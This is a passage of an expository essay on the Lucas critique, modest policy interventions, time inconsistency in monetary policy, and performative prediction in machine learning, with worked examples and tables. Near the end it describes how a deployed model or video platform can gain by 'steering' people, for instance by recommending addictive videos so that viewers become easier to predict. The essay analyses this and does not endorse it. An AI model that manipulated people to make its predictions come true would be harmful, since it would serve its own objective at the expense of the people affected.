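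| Lubik and Surico, milder change (1.5 to 2.5 points) | Corrected | 16% | 23% |

The standard test also detected the break in the interest rate equation in 91% of the large-change samples, but only 9% of the breaks in the inflation equation. This is direct evidence against Rudebusch's argument that a test that can find breaks in the policy rule would find them elsewhere.

The two studies also differ in how strongly they assume early policy responded to inflation. When a central bank raises its interest rate by less than inflation rises, expecting higher inflation can cause it, just as forecasting a bank run can cause one. More than one path for the economy is then consistent with rational expectations. Rudebusch's method required a single stable path, so he raised the early rules' response to inflation from about 0.8 to 1.1 where necessary and raised the later ones in proportion. Lubik and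 Surico kept the weak early response, which made the change in policy much more disruptive.

In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in output or inflation. The corrected test found breaks in all three equations, with best estimates of 1980 for the Federal Reserve's rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. This order fits the critique, because the policy rule changed first, after Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in 1979 and turned it firmly against inflation. But the dates alone can't rule out another cause from about the same time. There is fairly good evidence that economic relationships shifted after the largest change in postwar US monetary policy, but much less evidence that they shift after ordinary changes.

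### What counts as a small intervention?

Central banks rarely announce a new rule, and more often hold interest rates a little higher or lower than people expected. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when economists can safely analyse such moves with an ordinary fitted model.

In one theory, policy switches at random between two regimes, one with slow growth in the money supply and one with fast growth. People can't see which regime they are in, so they infer it from the central bank's actions using Bayes' rule. An unusual policy move has a direct effect, which is the effect it would have if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same. It may also lead people to think the regime has changed and adjust their behaviour. Lucas's critique concerns this second effect, which an ordinary fitted model leaves out.

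Leeper and Zha's measure compares the direct effect of a planned series of moves with the usual effect of policy surprises over the same period. Let C(s) be the effect of a typical surprise after s months, and e(s) the size of the planned surprise made s months before the end of the period, in standard deviations. Then

Z = [C(0)e(0) + C(1)e(1) + …] / √[C(0)² + C(1)² + …]

An intervention is *modest* if the absolute value of Z is well below 2. Such an intervention looks like the ordinary variation people have already seen under the current regime, so they have no reason to revise their beliefs.

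Even a small push can raise Z substantially if it persists. Suppose every surprise has the same lasting effect, and the central bank pushes in one direction by *a* standard deviations every month for *K* months. The formula then reduces to *Z* = *a*√*K*. With a push of a third of a standard deviation, too small to notice in a single month, *Z* reaches 2 after three years.

Leeper and Zha simulated two interventions of the same total size in a model where money grows about 3% a year in one regime and about 13% in the other. In the first, the central bank adds two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. People gradually become almost certain that the fast-growth regime has arrived, and their reaction lowers output by nearly 4%, cancelling the direct boost. In the second, the bank adds eight standard deviations a month for four months and then stops. People quickly conclude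 that the regime has changed, but they change their minds just as quickly, and after four years their reaction has almost no effect on output.

The result depends on how different the regimes are. With money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, roughly matching US experience, people's beliefs barely moved in the first case. A high score is therefore a warning that the model may fail, not proof that it will. A low score can also mislead if people were already unsure which regime they were in.

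In a model of the US economy, the measure shows that even holding interest rates constant can be a large departure from usual policy. The Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.2% in September 1990. Keeping it there for four years would have scored −7.09 for output and 6.69 for unemployment, because the Fed normally lowers rates when the economy is weak and would have had to move further and further from its usual policy.

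By contrast, raising the rate to about 9% over the next four months, instead of letting it fall to 6.9% as happened, scored only −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Even so, in the model the tighter policy raises the probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. A fitted model can therefore be useful for important decisions, as long as the controller stays close to its past behavior.

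### How good control hides the Phillips curve

A fitted relationship can also break down when people's behaviour hasn't changed. McLeay and Tenreyro explain in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* how this happens when a central bank sets policy well.

Let b again be the extra output that goes with an extra point of inflation, but write the Phillips curve with inflation on the left:

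π = x/b + u

Here π is inflation relative to the bank's target, x is output relative to normal, and u is a cost shock such as a rise in the price of oil. Suppose the bank can control output through interest rates and wants to keep π² + wx² as low as possible, where w is the weight it gives to output. A small rise in x raises π by 1/b as much, so the best choice satisfies π/b + wx = 0, or

π = −wbx

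An economist who plots inflation against output will see this second line. If b is 2 and w is 0.25, the true Phillips curve slopes up, with half a point more inflation for each extra percent of output, but the data slope down just as steeply. After a cost shock of 2 points, the bank lets output fall 2% below normal and inflation rise 1 point above target.

Changes in demand would reveal the upward slope, since they push output and inflation in the same direction. But the bank offsets them for that reason, and if it does so perfectly, they don't appear in the data. In practice some get through, so the estimated slope falls somewhere between the two lines and flattens as the bank gets better at offsetting them. A government would be making a serious mistake if it concluded from the flat line that it could boost output without causing inflation.

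McLeay and Tenreyro find a robust Phillips curve in US data after allowing for the central bank's efforts to offset slumps, which can hide the curve. Comparing regions is one way to look for the curve, because a central bank with one national interest rate can't offset a slump in a single city. The regional result then has to be converted into a national figure, which usually takes a full model of the economy.

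This complicates the tests for breaks, because an equation can change when the policy rule changes even though the underlying behaviour is the same.

Vansteenberghe argues that the policy rule is just as hard to estimate as the Phillips curve. In the standard modern model, a central bank keeps inflation stable partly through how it would respond if inflation started to run away. If people believe the response would be harsh enough, inflation doesn't run away and the bank never has to act, so no amount of data from normal times can reveal how strong the response would have been. After reviewing seventy years of estimates, Vansteenberghe concludes that the credible methods often establish only a range of values, or only whether a relationship is positive or negative, and that central banks should make decisions suited to a range.

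### Do official forecasts change behaviour?

All of this evidence is indirect, because researchers inferred people's reactions from the movements of whole economies. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, come closer to isolating the effect of an official forecast. They studied growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to and advises governments. The sample covered 189 countries from 1990 to 2016, according to Wealth Professional's *Over-optimistic forecasts for the growth of economies may actually end up hurting them*.

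Forecasters may be optimistic about a country for reasons that also affect its later growth, so simply comparing optimistic and cautious forecasts would be misleading. Beaudry and Willems instead used differences between IMF mission chiefs, who each lead the IMF's work on a country. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, and their assignment to countries is partly random. A country that happens to get an optimistic chief therefore gets a more optimistic forecast for reasons unrelated to its economy. This provides a comparison that was missing for the Citrini memo.

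Beaudry and Willems found that overly optimistic growth expectations cause economic contractions a few years later, apparently because governments and private borrowers take on too much debt. In an earlier version of the paper (Beaudry and Willems, 2018), they also linked past over-optimism to government budget problems and difficulty paying for imports and foreign debts. The American Economic Association's *How do overly optimistic growth forecasts affect a nation's economy?* gives the example of Portugal, where the government and private sector borrowed heavily in the early 2000s, expecting better times, before the 2008 financial crisis.

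The forecast is eventually self-defeating here. People borrow in response to it, which may support growth for a while, but the debt later pulls growth below the forecast. A forecaster who checked only the first year's results could miss the later shortfall.

The study's main weakness is that an optimistic mission chief may encourage a government to spend more as well as publish an optimistic forecast. Even though chiefs are assigned by chance, the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the forecast. Either way, an official adviser's optimism appears to change what a country does.

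### Acting often and strongly

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how quickly an ambitious controller can leave the safe range. They asked what path of interest rates a US policymaker should have chosen at the start of 2006 for the next two years, using only data available by then. In one version, where the policymaker surprises people every quarter, the recommended rates were well above the actual ones, and reaching them took large surprises for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that it is hard to believe people would go on being surprised.

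In the other version, the policymaker announces the path in advance. This removes the need for constant surprises, but people have to believe the announcement, and the data have to contain enough past announcements to learn from.

The results also depended on how the policy was chosen. Many economists plug their best estimates into the calculation as if they were certain. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this with a method that weighs every plausible set of values. In simulations, the plug-in method's typical shortfall from the best possible policy was almost eight times as large as the other method's in the surprise version, and three times as large with announced paths. Allowing for uncertainty also made the recommended surprise path smoother and more moderate, but it doesn't solve the Lucas problem, because both methods used a model fitted to the old policy.

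An AI system could adjust policy far more often than a committee that meets every few weeks. Under the formula Z = a√K, a steady push of a tenth of a standard deviation per move raises Z to 2 after 400 moves. That takes 33 years with monthly moves and 13 months with daily ones, assuming that people see every move and that each has the same lasting effect. Small steps are therefore no protection if they all go in the same direction.

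A system that quickly offsets every change in demand also removes the variation it needs to keep its model accurate, a problem McLeay and Tenreyro describe. Its forecasts could look excellent while its estimate of the Phillips curve got worse. The historical evidence of stability is little reassurance here, because it comes from central banks that mostly kept policy within a familiar range. Rudebusch himself warned that a model that had held up through past policy changes might be unsuitable for judging rules outside that experience.

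## Would a model of people's motives let a controller choose the best policy?

A controller that relies on a fitted model has to stay close to past policy. Economists who wanted to judge untried rules therefore began to model the reasons for people's behaviour, to predict how people would behave under each rule. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, quotes Lucas, who in 1980 described the task as writing a computer program that takes policy rules as input and outputs statistics on the resulting economy.

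### From motives to behaviour

Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, gives a small example about students deciding whether to study engineering. A higher fee this year puts some of them off. A higher fee expected next year has the opposite effect, because it gives them a reason not to wait. With made-up numbers, and fees in thousands of dollars,

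new students = 1,000 − 100 × (fee now) + 60 × (fee expected next year)

Suppose the fee has varied at random around 5 for many years. Students then expect a fee of 5 next year whatever the fee is now, so the data fit the line 1,300 − 100 × (fee now). An economist who uses this line to judge a permanent rise from 5 to 6 will predict a loss of 100 students. The true loss is 40, because students will also expect a fee of 6 next year and so will gain nothing by waiting.

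The economist needs to know the 60 to predict the 40, but can't get it from the fitted line, because the constant of 1,300 could equally come from 1,200 + 20 × 5. The 60 has to come from a theory of why students enrol, such as one that specifies how much they lose by waiting a year. If the theory is wrong, the prediction will be wrong too.

A *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model applies this method to a whole economy. It is dynamic because people plan ahead, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general equilibrium because prices adjust until all markets clear together. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built the first full DSGE model in 1982, according to the Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). The modeller writes down what households want, what firms can produce and what rule the government follows.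 A computer then looks for behaviour that is best for each household and firm given their expectations, and that makes those expectations correct. To compare policies, the modeller changes only the policy rule and solves the model again.

The parameters that DSGE models hold fixed when policy changes mostly describe preferences and technology. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) uses a textbook version with 15 variables. Its households value next quarter's wellbeing at 99% of this quarter's, and 2.5% of the capital stock wears out each quarter. The central bank eventually raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. To study a tougher central bank, an economist changes the 1.5 to 3, leaves the 99% and the 2.5% alone, and solves the model again. Central banks have much larger versions, such as the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, which has 230 variables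 in the form Xu tested.

### Do preferences and technology stay the same?

Xu's textbook model also contains a cost of changing prices, which matches an economy where about two-thirds of firms leave their prices alone in any quarter. That share is believable when inflation is 2%, but firms would change prices far more often if inflation were 50% a year, so the share depends on policy. Technology can also respond to policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977) point out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that patents give people a reason to invent, so patent policy affects later technology.

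Defenders of these models can respond by letting firms choose when to change prices and inventors choose how much research to do, and treating only the costs behind those choices as fixed. This is reasonable, but each such extension adds theory that is hard to test against data, and the new parameters may not stay fixed either. Also, a model that takes tastes as given can't represent a policy that changes them.

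Glasner argues in Uneasy Money that even microeconomic relationships such as demand curves depend on the wider economy. This is a good objection to measuring a demand curve in a boom and using it in a slump, but a weaker one to DSGE models, which derive demand from preferences and allow it to change.

Building a model from people's motives doesn't guarantee that its parameters will stay the same when policy changes. Economists still have to test this, and they have found breaks in the parameters of some models designed to be immune to the Lucas critique.

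### What if people expect the rule to change?

In 1982 Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the Lucas critique to Lucas's own remedy. Economists who use the remedy compare people who expect the old rule to last forever with people who expect the new one to. But if governments can change their rules, people with rational expectations know this and allow for it.

Suppose students have learned that only half of any rise in the normal fee lasts into the next year. When the normal fee rises from 5 to 6, they expect next year's fee to be 0.5 higher, and enrolment falls by 100 − 60 × 0.5 = 70. The fitted line predicts a fall of 100, which is too large, and the standard remedy predicts a fall of 40, which is too small.

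Grossman shows that the two steps of the remedy need opposite assumptions. Treating the normal fee as constant is a good approximation for estimating past behaviour only if changes in it fade quickly, but for predicting the effect of a change only if changes last. He concludes that the standard method instead estimates what would have happened if another rule had always been in force.

Grossman reports that Thomas Sargent conceded the contradiction but defended the method because the alternative would "subvert normative economics". A model that included how governments change their rules would predict what the government will do, leaving the economist no open choice to advise on. This explains why economists want to keep the method, but it doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

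A more useful defence of the standard method is that its error is small when people expect the new rule to last. If students think 95% of a fee rise will survive, enrolment falls by 43, which is close to 40. The method is therefore a fair guide only for a controller that rarely changes its rule. Economists can also include rule changes in the model. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon built a model in which people know the possible rules and the chance of switching between them, and Leeper and Zha did something similar with slow and fast money growth.

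### Can households forecast that well?

Rational expectations require households to make difficult forecasts even if the policy rule never changes. In a model with one typical household, future wages and interest rates depend on a few totals, such as the capital stock, so the household only has to forecast those. When households differ, future interest rates depend on the whole distribution of wealth and income, because rich and poor households save and work differently. Each household then has to forecast that distribution.

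In Moll's example, someone with rational expectations who is deciding whether to take out a mortgage would forecast interest rates by forecasting how much wealth everyone else in the economy will have. Even a simplified version of that wealth distribution might be a list of 100,000 numbers. Mathematicians call the resulting problem the "Master equation". Moll argues that if economists' best computers struggle to solve it, households are not solving it either. In 1935, Oskar Morgenstern similarly objected that a person with perfect foresight would have to know how everyone else's actions affect prices.

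One reply is that people can act as if they had solved a problem they couldn't write down. Imas, in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, retells Milton Friedman's example of expert pool players, who make good shots without knowing the formulas for the balls' paths. Pool players can do this because they have had years of practice and the physics never changes, but a household facing a new policy rule has had no practice with it. Moll cites experimental evidence that people's beliefs are further from rational in new situations, which are the ones a controller most needs to predict when considering an untried rule.

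The other main reply is that dropping the assumption leaves too much freedom. Expectations can be wrong in endless ways, and a modeller who can pick any of them can get almost any result. Moll accepts this and proposes that a replacement should make the models easier to solve, fit the evidence on what people expect, and let expectations respond to policy. The last requirement rules out simply putting survey answers into the model, because people would give different answers under a different policy.

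Moll suggests that people in the models should forecast prices directly and learn from experience, but he does not claim to have a finished replacement for rational expectations. Until economists have one, a controller's predictions about a new rule will depend on a guess about how quickly people learn it.

### Can a neural network learn the structure?

A neural network could also learn from data how behaviour depends on policy, without relying on a theory. In late 2025 Imas and a co-author tried this with a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. They simulated a New Keynesian economy (a DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly) under many parameter values. They trained the transformer on the results and tested it on parameter values not included in its training data.

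Over 50 periods, the transformer's predictions of output, inflation and interest rates were almost the same as the true values, except at the highest peaks and lowest troughs. A linear regression on past values, similar to the models Lucas criticised, had a mean squared error about ten times as large. The transformer did less well at tracing the effects of a single shock. It generally got the direction right at first and the rough size right later, but it added swings that the true economy didn't have.

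This test was easier than it sounds. The transformer received the economy's true parameters and shocks as inputs, which economists studying a real economy don't have. The blog post *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* points out that those inputs fully determine a standard DSGE model's output, so the network only had to learn the model's arithmetic. The test parameters also came from the same distribution as the training parameters. According to the post, performance got worse when Apoorva Lal tested parameters from further outside the training range.

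Imas and the co-author responded with a version in which the transformer saw only the economy's outcomes. The transformer clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. But the filter had only one history to learn from, as the post notes, so the comparison doesn't establish much about policy changes.

Xu tested policy changes more directly, by training networks on simulated economies under one rule and then measuring how well they predicted the next quarter under another. The table gives the transformer's errors relative to the variables' normal variation. Under the rule used in training, errors in the main tests ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08.

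| Change of policy | Error after training on the old rule only | Error after training on many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A new carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same change in the European Central Bank's model | 0.16 | 0.25 |

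The first four changes move the economy out of its usual range, and the network trained on the old rule fails badly there. A tougher central bank makes the economy more stable, so conditions mostly stay within the range covered by the network's training data.

Xu notes that the wider training data behind the improvement in the last column covered the rules used in the test, so the network did not have to extrapolate. The result still suggests that a network can learn how behaviour varies with the rule if it is trained on enough rules. But a real country has had only a few. The other examples have to come from simulated data, which Xu warns can be "confidently wrong", and the network will learn whatever mistakes the simulated economy contains.

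Chib and Tan's *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) uses simulated data in this way for ordinary forecasting. It adds DSGE simulations to 231 quarters of real data from 1960 to 2017, and the simulations make up about 90% of the total. According to the blog post of the same name, the network learned how persistent spells of near-zero interest rates are but predicted their ends poorly. The network also predicted extreme deflation with high confidence when the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s arrived.

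### Steering an economy like a spacecraft

If a controller somehow had a correct model, choosing the best policy might look like an engineering problem. Many economists treated it as one in the 1970s, using *optimal control*, the mathematics that engineers use to guide aircraft and spacecraft. Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, counted about fifty models to which economists had applied it. The models covered eight countries and ranged from one equation to more than 300.

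In a typical application, a list x(t) describes the economy, with entries such as consumption, employment and prices. A second list, u(t), holds the controller's instruments, such as taxes and the money supply. The model is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where A and B are tables of estimated numbers. The controller wants to keep x and u close to target values, so it minimises the sum of the squared gaps, with larger weights on the gaps it cares about most. It can do this by working backwards. It finds the best final action for every state the economy might be in, then the best action in the period before, given what it will do in the last one, and so on back to the present.

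When economists applied this method to past years, the solutions had less unemployment and more inflation than actually occurred. Kendrick thought the gains could have been substantial in the Eisenhower years. In the Kennedy years, the trade-off was only slightly better than along an ordinary Phillips curve. Some economists had also begun to use methods in which the controller learns about the economy while steering it. Citing Kydland and Prescott, Kendrick included in his list of problems for future research that merely announcing a control policy might change people's behaviour and so make the policy worse than it looked.

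### Planning against people who plan ahead

Kydland and Prescott argued that optimal control is the wrong tool for economic planning, even if the model is correct and everyone agrees on the goal. Their reason was that people's current decisions depend on what they expect the government to do later, which makes planning a game against rational people. A spacecraft's current position, by contrast, doesn't depend on what its engines will do later.

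Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people build there anyway, protecting their houses will be worth the cost. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who understand this will not believe it. They build their houses, and then the government builds the levees. It could have avoided the expense with a law against building there.

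The general argument needs only two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the policies in the two periods, a₁ and a₂ what people do in each, and S how well society does. People choose a₁ while looking ahead to p₂. A small increase in p₂ therefore changes S by

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂p₂) + (∂a₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂a₁ + (∂S/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂a₁)]

The best plan makes this whole sum zero. By period 2, a₁ has already happened and the controller can't affect it, so the last term, which measures how the expected policy influenced people's earlier actions, drops out of the controller's calculation. The controller then sets only the sum of the first two terms to zero and generally picks a different p₂ from the one it had planned. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

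Taxes on savings have the same problem. A government that wants people to save should promise a moderate tax. But once they have saved, the capital exists whatever the tax rate, and taxing it does less harm than taxing work. In the Nobel Prize account's example, the government needs more revenue than capital alone can provide, so it takes all the income from capital. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

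### An inflation promise that nobody believes

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation. Let U be unemployment, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect, all in percent. Suppose that

U = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

so that unemployment is 5% unless inflation surprises people. The controller wants both unemployment and inflation to be low, and its loss is U² + π².

If the controller can commit to a level of inflation in advance, people will expect that level, and unemployment will be 5% whatever level it chooses. Its best choice is then zero inflation, which gives a loss of 25.

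Suppose people expect zero inflation but the controller is still free to choose the inflation rate, π. Its loss is (5 − π)² + π², which is lowest when inflation is 2.5%. Unemployment then falls to 2.5% and the loss is only 12.5, so the controller has an incentive to break its promise.

People who know what the controller wants will anticipate this choice. But if they expect 2.5% inflation, the controller's best choice becomes 3.75%. In general, if people expect inflation of πᵉ, the controller's best choice is (5 + πᵉ)/2, which equals πᵉ only when πᵉ is 5%. People therefore expect 5% inflation and get it. Unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss is 50.

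| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 25 |
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 100 |

The last row shows that keeping its original promise isn't enough to solve the controller's problem. If people expect 5% and the controller delivers zero, unemployment doubles.

The controller has a correct model and makes the best available choice at every point, yet its loss is twice what it would be if it had no choice. Kydland and Prescott stress that the trouble with such policymakers is not that they are "stupid or evil".

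Moll's argument casts doubt on whether people are very good at forecasting, but the result can hold even if they aren't. Suppose people expect the same inflation as last year, and each year the controller does what is best for that year alone. Starting from zero, inflation will be 2.5%, 3.75% and 4.375% in the first three years, with losses of 12.5, about 28 and about 38. Compared with keeping inflation at zero, the controller does better in the first year and worse after that. A controller that looked further ahead would choose lower inflation, because it would take into account the later losses from raising expectations. Kydland and Prescott agree that optimal control would be suitable if expectations followed past prices mechanically, but they think people also react to what they know about the government.

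They also simulated a government that doesn't understand any of this. It uses a fitted model to set an investment tax credit, then refits the model and resets the credit each time firms change their behaviour. The process usually settled, but they could always find a simple rule that did better, usually substantially better. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was doing much worse than it would have with no active policy. In another, the process never settled and the fluctuations grew with each round. They simulated only a few cases, with parameter values they chose, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

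### Rules and reputations

Kydland and Prescott proposed using economic theory to compare policy rules in advance and adopting one that works well. They preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when the government departed from them. They also suggested that changes to monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only after two years, which would make surprise changes almost impossible.

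But a simple rule can't respond to events its designers didn't foresee. According to the Nobel Prize account, a fixed inflation rate or exchange rate could cause such large swings in output that it would be better to leave the government free to choose. A rule that sets in advance how policy will respond to each kind of shock avoids this problem, but it is harder to write and for the public to check.

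Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments should hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example gives inflation four times as much weight as the public does, people will expect 1.25% inflation instead of 5%, and the loss by the public's measure will fall from 50 to about 26.6. But the stricter banker responds less to shocks. If a shock adds 2 points to unemployment after people have formed their expectations, a banker who shares the public's preferences removes 1 point of it, while the stricter banker removes only 0.4.

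Reputation can also help. Suppose that people trust the controller until it breaks its promise and then expect 5% inflation forever. Breaking the promise reduces the loss by 12.5 once and adds 25 in every later period. If the controller gives each period's loss a fraction d of the weight it gives the previous period's, it will keep its promise as long as 25d/(1 − d) is at least 12.5, that is, if d is at least one-third. A patient controller can easily meet this condition, but it is much harder for one that is about to leave office. The result also depends on people being able to tell a broken promise from bad luck.

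Since the early 1990s many governments have made their central banks more independent and given them explicit inflation targets. The reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew heavily on this research. The Nobel Prize account cites studies across countries and over time suggesting that independence can reduce inflation without raising average unemployment. This evidence is encouraging but not proof, because a public that strongly dislikes inflation may be more likely both to have low inflation and to want an independent central bank.

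### Could software make a more credible promise?

A government could try to commit itself by handing the decision to software that applies a published rule. The software would apply the rule even when a surprise would be useful, which removes the temptation to deviate at the moment of decision. Software could also make complicated rules easier to trust. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that the public would notice any departure, but if the code and input data are public, anyone can rerun even a complicated rule and compare the result with what the government did.

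But whoever controls the software can still override it. When people expect zero inflation, an override cuts the loss from 25 to 12.5, just as it would if a central bank broke its promise. If people think an override is likely, they will expect inflation even if the code is written to prevent it. The promise is therefore only as credible as the procedure for changing the software. A two-year delay on updates would make it more credible, but the same delay would also help a human central bank.

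The designers could instead change the software's goal so that it has no incentive to create surprise inflation. If it targets 5% unemployment rather than zero, surprise inflation won't bring it closer to its goal, so it will choose zero inflation. But the designers would have to know what level of unemployment the economy can sustain and update the target when that level changes. Each update would give the government a chance to quietly set a more ambitious target.

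An AI system that searches for the best action afresh each period makes policy in the way Kydland and Prescott warned against. If its goal is to minimize the loss in the example, a better search will only make it reach 5% inflation more reliably. To commit the system to zero inflation, its designers would have to choose a rule in advance and prevent the system from departing from it, even when the system correctly calculates that departing would help.

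## How does machine learning define the problem?

In Kydland and Prescott's examples, the government knows how people respond to policy but has trouble keeping its promises. Machine-learning researchers usually start with a predictive model and some data, but no theory of why people behave as they do. They therefore needed a way to describe how people react without having to explain why.

The usual way to build a predictive model is *supervised learning*. A computer receives examples that pair a person's features, x, with an outcome, y. A bank's examples might pair past borrowers' incomes and debts with whether they repaid. The computer looks for the model parameters, θ, that give the lowest average loss on these examples. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is, often by its squared error. The method assumes that future borrowers come from the same probability distribution, D, as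 past ones, whichever model the bank uses.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the data distribution D with a function D(θ), called the *distribution map*, which gives the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Deploying a model can change people's features, their outcomes, or both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. Software that decides which patients staff see first may change who comes to the hospital, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts which patients will soon return may lead staff to offer them extra care, so that patients with the same features return less often. Lucas was concerned with the second type of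 change, in which the relation between features and outcomes shifts.

### Stable and optimal models

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of the model with parameters θ on data from D. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the people the model is predicting.

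A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the resulting data better:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ

Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model. A model θ* is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would produce:

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

The *sensitivity* of the distribution map is a number ε that limits how far the data can shift when the model changes:

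W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × (distance between θ and θ′)

W is the "earth mover's distance" between two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a marker X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast and the true chance of heads are

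forecast = 0.5 + θX

chance of heads = 0.5 + μX + εθX

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If the forecast had no effect, the coin would land heads 70% of the time when X is +1 and 30% when X is −1. The two cases are symmetric, so we only need to consider X = +1.

A forecaster who fits a model to the original data will forecast 70%, so θ is 0.2. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74%, so the forecast is now 4 percentage points too low.

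The best fit to the data produced by θ is μ + εθ. A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. This model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

To find the optimal model, the forecaster needs the performative risk. If the chance of heads is p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first part comes from the randomness of the coin and the second from the error in the forecast. Substituting p = 0.7 + 0.2θ and f = 0.5 + θ gives

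PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

This is lowest when −0.4 + 1.2θ = 0, so θ is one-third. The general formula is μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Model | θ | Forecast | Chance of heads | Loss from randomness | Loss from forecast error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

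The optimal model's forecast is almost 7 points too high, but the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. If forecasts were self-defeating instead, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model would forecast 64% for a coin that then landed heads 67% of the time, because a higher forecast would push the coin closer to 50%, making it harder to predict.

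A forecaster can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether any other model fits the data better. The forecaster can't check optimality this way, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. In the bank run from the first section, the forecast that each depositor has a 50% chance of withdrawing is stable, but its average squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are also stable and have no error. Perdomo's forecasts that explain none of the variation in outcomes are stable too, yet no other model has a higher performative risk.

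### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering corresponds to two parts of performative risk. If D(0) is the distribution before the new model's deployment, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(0)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(0))]

The first term measures learning, and the bracket measures steering, which is the change in loss caused by changing people. A negative steering term means people have become easier to predict. For the coin, the learning term is 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ² and the steering term is −0.4θ².

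| Model | Learning | Steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.2125 | −0.025 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.183 |

The optimal model is the worst of the three at predicting the original coin, and its advantage comes entirely from steering. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a video platform could do the same. It could reward creators for making consistent videos, whose popularity is easier to predict, or recommend addictive ones to keep viewers watching.

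### Who has the power to steer?

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in people's data through any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two, such as in hours of video watched. E is the expected value. The answer depends on which actions and which differences the investigator counts.

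The power P limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that the performative risk of a model fitted to existing data is at most 4LP above the optimal model's, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no power, which can learn but not steer, to a small seller who has to accept the market price.

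Competition reduces this power. Suppose that C equal lenders share the same customers, who react to the lenders' models as the coin reacts to its forecast, and that each lender's model has 1/C of the combined effect. If every lender makes its best choice given what the others do, they will all choose

θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C)

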